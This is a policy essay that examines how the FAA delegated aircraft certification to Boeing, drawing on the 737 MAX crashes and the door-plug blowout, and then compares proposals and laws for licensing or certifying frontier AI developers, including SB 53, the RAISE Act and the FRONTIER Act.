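Congress first allowed the government to delegate this kind of work in the 1920s, according to an expert panel's 2024 report, FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. For decades, the FAA mostly appointed individual engineers and inspectors inside companies. A 2005 rule let it authorize whole organizations, and the ODA program began in 2009. The FAA wanted to standardize its oversight and reduce its workload, according to a 2024 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying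 and Resolving Boeing Production Issues*.

The FAA distinguishes the company, which it calls the ODA holder, from the ODA unit, the group of employees who do the agency's work. The company must have enough qualified people and follow an FAA-approved manual. It must also give unit members the authority they need and protect them from interference and conflicting duties. Boeing's unit has more than 1,000 members.

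While performing a delegated task, a unit member is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. But many members also do ordinary work for Boeing, which decides their pay and promotions. A whistleblower report from the Senate Commerce Committee describes an extreme case in which an engineer named Kucera was responsible for testing engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing GE engines to pass the same tests.

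Verification engineers at European companies face similar pressure, but EASA can still question what they sign, whereas a unit member in the United States can make the final decision on the FAA's behalf.

Congress once planned to bring the United States closer to the European model. The Vision 100 act of 2003 authorized the FAA to issue design organization certificates, starting seven years later. A company holding one would have certified in its own name that its designs met the rules. Congress extended the plan to production in 2012, but the FAA never put these certificates into use. In 2020, after the MAX crashes, Congress repealed the provision and replaced it with a duty to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA.

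### What MCAS did and how it grew

The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing gave the MAX larger engines, mounted farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep maneuvers. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could move the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilot.

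The first version of MCAS was meant for high-speed maneuvers that airline pilots almost never fly. It acted only when it received signals of both a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and a high g-force. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees.

Test flights in 2016 showed that the aircraft also needed MCAS at low speeds. The stabilizer has less effect when the aircraft is slow, so Boeing let MCAS move it by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before. Boeing also dropped the g-force condition, because a slow aircraft near a stall may not produce a high g-force. MCAS then depended on the angle of attack alone, which it read from a single sensor.

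That sensor could fail just after takeoff and wrongly indicate that the nose is dangerously high. Under the original design, MCAS would not have acted, because the g-force would have been normal. Under the new design, MCAS pushes the nose down while the aircraft is still close to the ground. If the pilots correct this with the electric trim switches, MCAS can act again a few seconds later. Two activations without a correction would move the stabilizer almost to its physical limit.

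Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took about ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

### What the FAA did not know

The FAA at first kept the review of the flight-control safety assessment, then delegated it to Boeing's unit. This was defensible for the original MCAS, which had little authority and would rarely operate. But Boeing later expanded MCAS, and AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that the company did not submit certification documents to the FAA about the changes. Some FAA flight-test staff knew that MCAS had changed, but key certification engineers did not.

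The FAA had not delegated the decision about how much training pilots would need, but its own employees still got it wrong. Boeing asked the agency's training specialists to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed because they mistakenly believed that the system still activated only in extreme maneuvers. Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty angle-of-attack reading had repeatedly triggered MCAS. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing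 all 157 people on board.

### Whose errors they were

Boeing let one sensor trigger a powerful function, relied on optimistic assumptions about pilots, and did not make sure the FAA understood the final version. A company can make these basic design errors under any system of certification.

Boeing employees whose job was to represent the FAA failed to pass on important safety information, according to a letter to the agency from Senator Chuck Grassley that draws on a congressional investigation. Some had raised concerns inside Boeing but not with the FAA. This failure counts most directly against delegation, because delegated staff are supposed to give the agency knowledge it would otherwise lack.

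The FAA handed over the review without keeping track of what it had delegated, and it kept the MAX in service after the Lion Air crash. Grassley's letter also refers to cases where FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, and an honest, well-protected unit member could do little about that.

Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House committee's Democratic staff replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in less than five months, the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". The inspector general later confirmed that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process.

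### The inspector general's 2021 audit

In February 2021, DOT OIG published its audit of the 737 MAX's certification and of the FAA's oversight of Boeing's unit. It found that the FAA's guidance did not properly cover adding new technology to an old aircraft model. The FAA also did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

The audit also found that Boeing's structure did not give unit members enough independence. The FAA had not adopted a risk-based approach to oversight, which would have directed its attention to the most dangerous work. Engineers in the FAA's Boeing office struggled to certify aircraft and oversee the unit at the same time. The auditors doubted that the FAA could reliably identify the next serious safety problem at Boeing's unit.

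The inspector general made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them. The audit's web page still lists two as open, both concerning weaknesses that the MAX exposed. The first is to update the rule on how new requirements apply to changed versions of old aircraft. The second is to improve procedures in the group that decides on pilot training.

The FAA had also found direct evidence of interference. In 2020 it proposed a penalty of about $1.07 million, alleging that employees in two ODA units had reported to managers outside the approved structure between November 2017 and July 2019. It also alleged that Boeing managers outside the unit had pressured or interfered with its members between September 2018 and May 2019, a period that includes both crashes. Boeing settled this and a smaller case for $1.21 million, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification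 questions lack of FAA oversight*.

### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress kept delegation but tried to make it safer. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020, made several changes:

- The FAA must approve new unit members individually, where companies had previously been able to choose them.
- Companies may not interfere with unit members' work, and the FAA can impose larger penalties on those that do.
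- Makers of large airplanes must disclose safety-critical information, including information about systems that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command.
- Before delegating findings about a critical design feature, the FAA must check the maker's assumptions about how pilots will behave.
- Manufacturers must have a safety management system, as European design companies now must.

The act also required an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture and its use of delegated authority.

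The disclosure rule and the check on assumptions about pilots address the specific failures with MCAS. If they had applied in 2016, Boeing would have had to tell the FAA about the stronger version, and the FAA would have had to examine how quickly pilots were likely to respond. The ban on interference is harder to enforce, because a manager can hurt an engineer's career without mentioning a disputed finding.

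US aircraft manufacturing has been slow to adopt safety management systems. When the FAA asked for comments on them in 2009, Boeing said it expected little benefit to its own safety and compliance. In a 2015 settlement, Boeing pledged to adopt one, and the FAA accepted the system at Boeing's commercial airplane division in 2020. The FAA did not publish a binding rule for manufacturers until April 2024, and existing manufacturers have until May 2027 to implement it.

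### What the expert panel heard

The panel, whose members included specialists from NASA and the FAA, worked from March 2023 to February 2024. It studied seven surveys and more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, and held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA employees. At Boeing, it spoke to people at every level, from production workers to a board member. The report contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

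In 2021 Boeing separated the unit's administration from the company's design engineers and business divisions. In 2022 it gave unit members an ombudsperson, a neutral person they could take concerns to. The panel concluded that the reorganization had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings used to decide whom to furlough.

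Some unit members said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or made unrequested changes to their assignments. Some engineers still reported to their old supervisors despite the new organization chart. Supervisors outside the unit also took part in the annual audits of engineers' FAA work. A supervisor who wanted an aircraft delivered on time could therefore influence both an engineer's pay and the official assessment of her independence.

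Many Boeing employees also doubted that Speak Up, the company's confidential reporting system, would keep them anonymous, and preferred to tell their managers about problems. But some hesitated to do that for fear of retaliation, because a manager might have to investigate a report from within their own chain of command. The panel could not verify that Boeing systematically recorded and resolved concerns that employees raised with managers.

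These methods were better suited to finding out how retaliation might work than to measuring how common it was. The panel relied mainly on qualitative evidence, and some interviewees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel also asked Boeing for measurements of whether its reforms of the unit were working. Boeing provided none, and the panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring the reforms' effectiveness.

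The panel also calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4 percent of Boeing's 2022 annual incentive award for executives. It found problems at the FAA too. Staff there said managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled the agency's own oversight team and unit members without consulting them.

### A different failure in the factory

MCAS was a design problem, but the next major failure came from a production error. On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for repairs and put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place.

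Because a new aircraft may not match the design the FAA approved, each one also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms at the end of production that it is safe to operate. Boeing's unit used to issue these certificates for the MAX, but the FAA took over the task in November 2019. It did the same for the 787 in February 2022 because of problems with production quality.

Boeing delivered the Alaska Airlines aircraft in October 2023, so the FAA itself had issued the aircraft's certificate. By the time the aircraft was finished, an interior wall panel covered the spot where the bolts were missing. Taking work back from a company doesn't help much if the government's inspector arrives after the defect has been covered.

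DOT OIG's October 2024 audit examined how the FAA oversaw the earlier stages. The FAA had carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, though its rules required only 54. But final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes. If each audit covered one process, 300 audits would have covered less than 5 percent of them, even if every audit had been at Boeing.

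The FAA also targeted its audits poorly. Inspectors often picked processes they already knew and rarely visited outside the first shift from Monday to Friday, although some tasks took place only at other times. They recorded which process they had examined only if they found a problem. Boeing had data showing which areas and shifts at its 787 factory produced the most rework, but the FAA did not ask for it.

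The audit made 16 recommendations. It also found that FAA managers had proposed expanding the functions of Boeing's unit without knowing that the agency was investigating allegations of undue pressure on unit members.

Boeing's internal checks on production are also weak. A 2024 memo from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reports that Boeing let some manufacturing workers inspect the quality of their own work. The FAA acknowledged that this appeared to pose an inherent conflict of interest. This conflict was separate from the ODA unit's because the workers were performing Boeing's own quality checks.

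### Pressure after the reforms

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It had found hundreds of quality violations at the 737 factories of Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems, and said Boeing had presented two unairworthy aircraft for certification.

One finding was that a Boeing employee outside the unit pressured a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had determined that the airplane did not comply with the applicable standards. This closely matches the behavior that the 2020 act was meant to stop.

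This case shows that interference still happened after it was banned, but not whether it became less common. The FAA said it had used its maximum legal authority in setting the fines, which Boeing had paid by September 2026, according to Insurance Business' *Boeing has quietly paid its $3.1 million FAA over multiple quality variations* (2026). The fines totaled well under a tenth of the price of one 737 MAX. Losing delegated authority probably matters more to Boeing, but the FAA was already preparing to return some of it.

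### How Boeing regained its authority

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. That September, it let Boeing's unit resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, and the unit and the agency alternated weeks. In July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could issue the certificates for all aircraft of both types, because eight months of data showed comparable production quality findings whether Boeing or the FAA issued them.

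Alternating weeks was a sensible test because both groups inspected aircraft from the same factories over the same period, so a large difference in results would have suggested that one was more lenient. The 2024 audit had criticized the FAA for having no criteria for returning authority to Boeing, and this comparison at least gave the agency relevant evidence. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was comparing the results, and both groups could miss the same hidden defect.

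Returning the work to Boeing may still improve safety. The FAA says its inspectors can now spend more time looking for problems earlier in production, where they would have had a better chance of seeing the missing bolts. That depends on whether the agency has also fixed how it chooses its audits.

The FAA continues to restrict Boeing in other ways. It capped 737 MAX production after the door plug accident and has since raised the limit from 38 aircraft a month to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Boeing must also complete an FAA audit before delivering aircraft from a new 737 assembly line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*). In November 2026, the inspector general opened another audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers. The office last audited the FAA's oversight of suppliers in 2008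 (Focal News, 2026, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*).

The reforms seem to have had more effect on design approval. In August 2026 the FAA approved the 737 MAX-7, a smaller version of the MAX, after almost a decade of review. The agency performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. It also required changes to the flight-control software, the alerting system and the engine anti-ice system. This is much closer to the scrutiny that MCAS should have received, although the FAA may not treat routine projects the same way as one under intense public attention.

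### How far the MAX counts against delegation

The FAA has good practical reasons to delegate. To replace Boeing's unit alone, it would have to hire or reassign more than 1,000 people, many with rare expertise. The expert panel found that experienced staff were already leaving both Boeing and the FAA. A government engineer who doesn't know a system well may also review it less effectively than a company engineer who has worked on it for years.

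Defenders of delegation can also point out that airline accident rates fell for decades while companies were doing much of the certification work, and that the inspector general described the FAA's historical safety record as excellent in a 2021 audit. This is good evidence that delegation is compatible with very safe flying, but weaker evidence that it is harmless, because engines, navigation, cockpit warnings and pilot training all improved over the same period.

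On this view, the MAX was a failure of oversight, and delegation remains sound in principle. Much of the evidence fits this view. The FAA made the training decision itself and got it wrong, and its managers sometimes overruled the people who objected. European regulators also accepted the MAX, relying largely on the FAA's work, so the crashes are not evidence that Europe's arrangement would have caught the problem.

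But the FAA has to know enough about a system to decide whether it can safely delegate the review, and delegating makes the agency less likely to learn that the system has changed. The 2020 disclosure rule helps if the company recognizes what is critical and the FAA has engineers who can understand the disclosures. Those engineers have to keep up with work they no longer do themselves, so safe delegation saves the agency less labor than the size of Boeing's unit suggests.

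## Proposals to license or certify frontier AI developers

Aviation regulators were already reviewing aircraft designs when they began delegating some of that work to companies. Frontier AI has had very little compulsory review to delegate, so proposals to license or certify its developers must first settle whether anyone needs permission at all and what the permission would apply to.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

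Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023 that a new agency should license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and be able to take the license away. An "effort" could be a whole company or a single training project. His written testimony was more specific and referred to licensing or registration for developing and releasing AI models above a threshold of capability. On that reading, the license would apply to a model, and OpenAI would presumably have needed permission again for the next one.

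*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and other researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and a way to enforce the standards. A regulator could punish violations afterward, or a government could require a license to deploy a frontier model widely and possibly another to develop one. Licensing would have applied mainly to deployment, so even a company with excellent procedures would have had to show that a particular model met the standards before releasing it.

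Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee that had heard Altman, published their own framework in September 2023. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would register with an independent oversight body, which could audit any company that sought a license. To keep its license, a company would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. This was the closest of the three proposals to an organization approval, because the conditions concerned how the company worked. But the framework did not describe any privileges of a license.

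The two senators later moved toward government review of products. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers above a compute threshold to have their models tested by a Department of Energy program before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. By then licensing had lost much of its support in Washington. OpenAI had advocated licensing in 2023, but the federal government later worried about overregulation and opposed state laws on frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

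### Why compute is a poor trigger

Many of these proposals need to define which models count as frontier models, and they usually do so by the amount of computation used in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue against starting with a computation threshold. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill vetoed by the governor in September 2024, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations. That number was a rough way to capture the generation after GPT-4, and no research showed that models become dangerous at that point.

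OpenAI's o1 exposed a weakness in that method. OpenAI trained it to reason at length before answering, and it performs better with more computing time per answer. A threshold based on training computation doesn't count this later computation, so the same model can become more capable without getting closer to the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expected new training methods to produce large gains with relatively little computation.

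Even training computation is hard to count. Developers now use AI models to generate some of their training data, and training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point. Suppose a developer uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations in its main run, 0.15 × 10^26 to generate data and 0.1 × 10^26 on work it had to discard. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, which is above the threshold, but leaving out either of the smaller amounts brings it below. Lawmakers could decide whether to count these amounts, but different states might decide differently, and developers would have a reason to plan their training around the rules.

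A fixed threshold also covers more ordinary models as computation gets cheaper. A regulator could keep raising it, but would need to understand each change in how developers train models. Using dangerous behavior as the trigger would be worse in one respect. The public still depends heavily on developers to discover such behavior, so a company could avoid regulation by not looking for it.

### What counts as a new model

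Ball and Ramakrishnan's second argument is that legal duties are hard to attach to individual releases. A law might require a safety report for each new model, but developers often make new systems by fine-tuning existing models, combining them or connecting them to other software. If every small adjustment counts as a new model, the developer has to write reports constantly, but if only a model trained from scratch counts, the law misses important changes.

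Under this proposal, the developer would instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its systems, and on how it looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. This would apply whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a product.

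This works well for disclosure, but a scheme that grants privileges would still need a rule for distinguishing minor changes from major ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan's "major decision" is already such a classification, and the company would be the first to apply it.

### Risks that belong to the company

Some dangers come from how a developer operates rather than from any one model. A developer might guard a training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and uses it to build powerful models. Or it might quietly abolish an internal committee that was supposed to stop unsafe releases. Even a perfect review of the developer's latest model would miss either problem.

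Other dangers come from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a company with one model that can carry out long tasks by itself but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that was trained on secret data about biological threats. Each might pass a review, but together they could help someone make a weapon. Dozens of small models working as a team could also do things that none could do alone. A regulator reviewing one model at a time would need to know what other models the company had and how it planned to use them.

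One proposal compares AI developers with banks. A drug maker usually can't make a pill more dangerous after shipping it, but a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe financial product risky. An AI service is more like the bank's product because the developer keeps running it, changing it and defending it against attacks. This is a good argument for continuing surveillance of the company but a weaker one for dropping product review, since a regulator can watch a company and also test its models.

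### A trigger is not an approval

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer their $1 billion spending trigger only as an example. Lawmakers could use spending on computation instead, or combine spending with a model threshold.

Crossing such a threshold identifies a company that might, in aviation terms, have to apply for an approval. The company has not yet been appraised and gains no right to release anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties for covered companies, without endorsing any, from publishing information about risky activities to the kind of constant inspection and licensing that nuclear power plants face.

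The obvious way to evade a spending trigger is to divide the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic. For example, banking regulators look at who controls a group of firms, and courts can sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners. Evasion should also be easy to notice when only five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

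Ball and Ramakrishnan have more trouble with dangerous models from smaller firms. If a company spending $50 million could build a model that helps people make biological weapons, the $1 billion trigger would not cover that company. They answer that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks, so rules for those developers would remain necessary even if they were no longer enough. If only a few smaller firms could build such models, lawmakers might write a second set of rules for them. If many could, Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer, and suggest investing heavily in protecting hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure. This is a serious limit, because a spending trigger works only while dangerous models remain expensive to build.

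### Certification by private bodies

Approving organizations can reduce a regulator's workload, and some people propose private regulators for the same reason. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed an early version with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. In their "regulatory markets", the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must buy oversight from one of these regulators but can choose which. A private regulator that fails can lose its license. Competition is supposed to encourage better and cheaper methods of oversight, which a government agency might be slow to invent.

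In 2023 Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly also proposed a national registry for large AI models that would give the government basic information about each model and how its developer had tested it. Registration is a much smaller step than certification, though a government could later make it unlawful to offer an unregistered model.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which private bodies authorized by government would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. In exchange, certified developers would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits over harm) when customers misuse their models, but not from liability under civil rights or consumer protection law. The government would authorize several private bodies so that different methods could compete.

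If a criminal used a certified developer's model to write software that shut down a hospital, the hospital would generally have to pursue the criminal. Without the protection, it might also sue the developer for failing to prevent the attack. A developer that stopped meeting its certifier's standards could lose its certificate and therefore the protection, and a certifier that ignored such failures could lose its authorization.

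The developer's reward is legal protection rather than faster release, since there is no release review to skip. The value of that protection depends on how likely courts are to hold developers responsible for misuse. But fear of lawsuits also gives developers a reason to be careful. If Ball's scheme removes some of that fear, the certifier has to prevent at least as much harm as the fear would have. If the certifier is too lenient, victims of misuse lose a legal remedy and get little in return.

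### How a verifier would get and lose its license

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most complete federal proposal for private oversight, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. It followed a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The Institute for Law & AI describes that draft as putting the government's testing center in charge of a similar system of private auditors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party for the FRONTIER Act and shows that the House referred it to committee on July 23.

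The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a new official in the Commerce Department license "independent verification organizations". An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for assessing developers, requiring them to correct problems, and keeping its methods current. The largest developers would have to hire one of these verifiers for continuing assessment, whereas Ball would let developers choose whether to take part.

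The verifier would examine the developer's safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and protective measures. It could see unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This is close to an excellence appraisal, but with an unusual standard. Protection would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a more useful model would be allowed to be more dangerous. Two honest verifiers could agree on everything they found in a company and still disagree about whether its protection was adequate, because only one of them expected the model to speed up medical research.

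The official would have to revoke a verifier's license in several circumstances, including these:

- The verifier's plan is materially misleading, or the verifier departs from it in a way that seriously weakens its work.
- The verifier loses its independence from the industry.
- New technology makes its methods obsolete.
- Models it has verified turn out to lack adequate protection.

In the last case, a verifier could keep its license by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This exception is sensible because without it, a verifier would have a reason to avoid the riskiest developers or to keep quiet about problems it had missed the first time.

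Ball was a fellow at Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, when he wrote his proposal. Fathom praised the bill for licensing competing verifiers instead of writing one testing method into law. That flexibility is valuable when tests become outdated within months, but the government official would need nearly as much expertise as the verifiers to know when a method is obsolete.

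### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, set thresholds for both the model and the company. California's law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it places additional duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both states use a revenue test only to identify these large developers, whereas the June federal draft would have excluded every developer with revenue of $50 million or less.

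California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish information about new frontier models and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York will also require safety frameworks, and will require incident reports within 72 hours. The state has opened registration for large developers, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

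Neither state approves developers. New York's registration requirement identifies them but doesn't assess how well they are run. Both laws also leave the release decision to the developer. A company that publishes what the law requires can launch a model the same day, without waiting for an official to approve its framework. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the two laws with a similar one in Illinois, which adds independent audits, and describes all three in terms of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

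These laws could still be useful to a future approval scheme. After a few years, a regulator would have frameworks, incident reports and explanations for changes, and could compare what each company had promised with what it did. The FDA had to ask nine volunteer companies for this kind of information.

### The federal proposals

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would sort developers into three tiers. Any company that had trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer would also need revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A "very large" one would need revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimated that about five companies would be in the top tier.

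All frontier developers would publish a report when they deployed a new or substantially modified model. Large developers would also need a safety framework and an annual audit, and very large ones would also need a licensed verifier. Because each higher tier requires both revenue and spending, a laboratory that had spent $15 billion but had no product to sell would stay in the lowest tier, with no verifier or audit, even if it were among the most advanced developers in the world.

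The bill repeats some of the difficulties that Ball and Ramakrishnan identified. It counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the 10^26 operations, but its definition doesn't mention generated data or failed runs. The official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to lower them if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computation.

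It also needs a rule for changes. A modification would be "substantial" if it significantly altered how a developer deployed a model and called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, for example by adding a feature or releasing the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works). The Commerce Department would write more detailed criteria within 180 days. Each large developer would describe in its framework how it decides whether a change qualifies. As in aviation, the company would be the first to classify a change, but the classification would determine only whether it had to publish a report.

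Under the July text, the government could stop a model only in an emergency. If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

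Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with two rivals that appeared by early December. It finds that FRONTIER remains the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have stopped states from adding new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but the revised version and both rivals would leave stronger state laws in place. This is a quick reversal from September, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would have overridden state AI laws while letting the government block unsafe models.

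Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a true licensing system for models rather than companies. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verifiers would assess it. Hashim and colleagues consider this system a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have government evaluators inside AI companies test models before they were used internally or released. The models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also let the government's testing center, CAISI, require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew and to keep a set level of human oversight. Because these requirements cover how a company does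 its research, they could apply before there was a finished model to review. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) annotates, would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release, within a deadline and with help from private assessors. CAISI could not block a release, and passing the evaluation would not give a developer blanket protection from lawsuits. The blueprint goes further than SB 53 but falls well short of the licensing agency OpenAI had asked for three years earlier.

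| Law or proposal | Whom it covers | What needs approval | What a developer may release without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Nothing | Any model, with the required publications |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Nothing | Any model, with the required publications |
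| OpenAI's blueprint | Frontier developers | Nothing, though CAISI evaluates models | Any model, after the evaluation |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Three tiers, based on computation, revenue and spending | The verifiers | Any model, unless an emergency order stops it |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier developers | Models, which must meet federal standards | Only what falls outside the tests |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Each advanced model | Only models that are not advanced enough to need a license |

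None of these proposals would give a developer a privilege in the aviation sense. Under the first four, a developer doesn't need one, because no official has to approve its releases. Under SAFE and MONITOR, a developer with a perfect record would face the same requirement for its next advanced model as one with a poor record.

The parts of an organization approval are in different bills. FRONTIER's verifiers would continuously assess the largest companies, and MONITOR would create an approval requirement that Congress could relax. A combined law could let a developer with good assessments release specified changes to a licensed model and report them afterward, but it would need a much better definition of a minor change than any Congress has written so far.

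### Newcomers and incumbents

A common objection to licensing is that it protects established companies from competition, because paperwork and audits cost a startup a larger share of its budget than they cost Google. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors answer with spending thresholds. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, an announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, argues that tying coverage to large investments in AI lets smaller innovators build new technology instead of dealing with federal red tape. This is a good answer for companies that make apps or train modest models.

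It works less well for a serious challenger to the leading developers, particularly if the scheme gives approved developers privileges. If an approved developer could release an improved model at once while a new competitor had to wait eight weeks for a review, the paperwork might cost both companies the same, but each of the newcomer's releases would be delayed by about two months. Many developers who build on these models switch between them about that often.

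The newcomer also has no record to appraise. A spending trigger can cover a company before it releases anything, since Ball and Ramakrishnan's version counts planned spending and the FRONTIER Act would apply once training had begun. But neither gives a regulator a reason to trust the company. EASA treats an unknown company like one with a low rating, and the FDA planned to review more of a newcomer's products. Either method is reasonable for frontier AI if the regulator has enough staff to review newcomers quickly. The regulator could also give a new company a narrow privilege after two or three good reviews, instead of making it wait years for a broad one. A newcomer shouldn't earn trust just by hiring experienced staff from a leading laboratory, because a company's procedures don't move with its former employees.

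### Who would influence the regulator

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains too much influence over the people who regulate it. The danger is considerable with frontier developers because they have the money, the experts and most of the information about their own models. Capture can begin before a regulator exists. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it already was to prevent a dangerous release. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates protested. The critics could respond only because someone had leaked the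 text.

Private verifiers would give developers another way to influence oversight. Developers would choose and pay them, so a verifier known for strictness might lose business. The July FRONTIER text would require verifiers to disclose their funding and would have Congress's auditors report every year on their independence. The threat of losing their license is supposed to deter verifiers from being lenient.

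That threat is weak if the government waits for disasters. Suppose, for illustration, that a strict verifier's client has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a lenient verifier's client has a 2 percent chance. The strict verifier's client would have about a 95 percent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and the lenient verifier's client about 82 percent. The government would therefore learn very little from a decade without a catastrophe about which verifier was strict. The bill would allow revocation for inadequate protection even if nobody had been harmed, but officials would have to find the inadequacy by checking models themselves. They could also assign verifiers to developers, which would remove much of the incentive to please the client.

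Both remedies need a capable agency. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the July bill on this point. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the June draft had at least authorized $100 million a year for CAISI. Private certification can reduce the number of government reviewers needed, but if Congress treats it as a reason not to hire any, the verifiers will effectively supervise themselves.

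### Open weights and foreign developers

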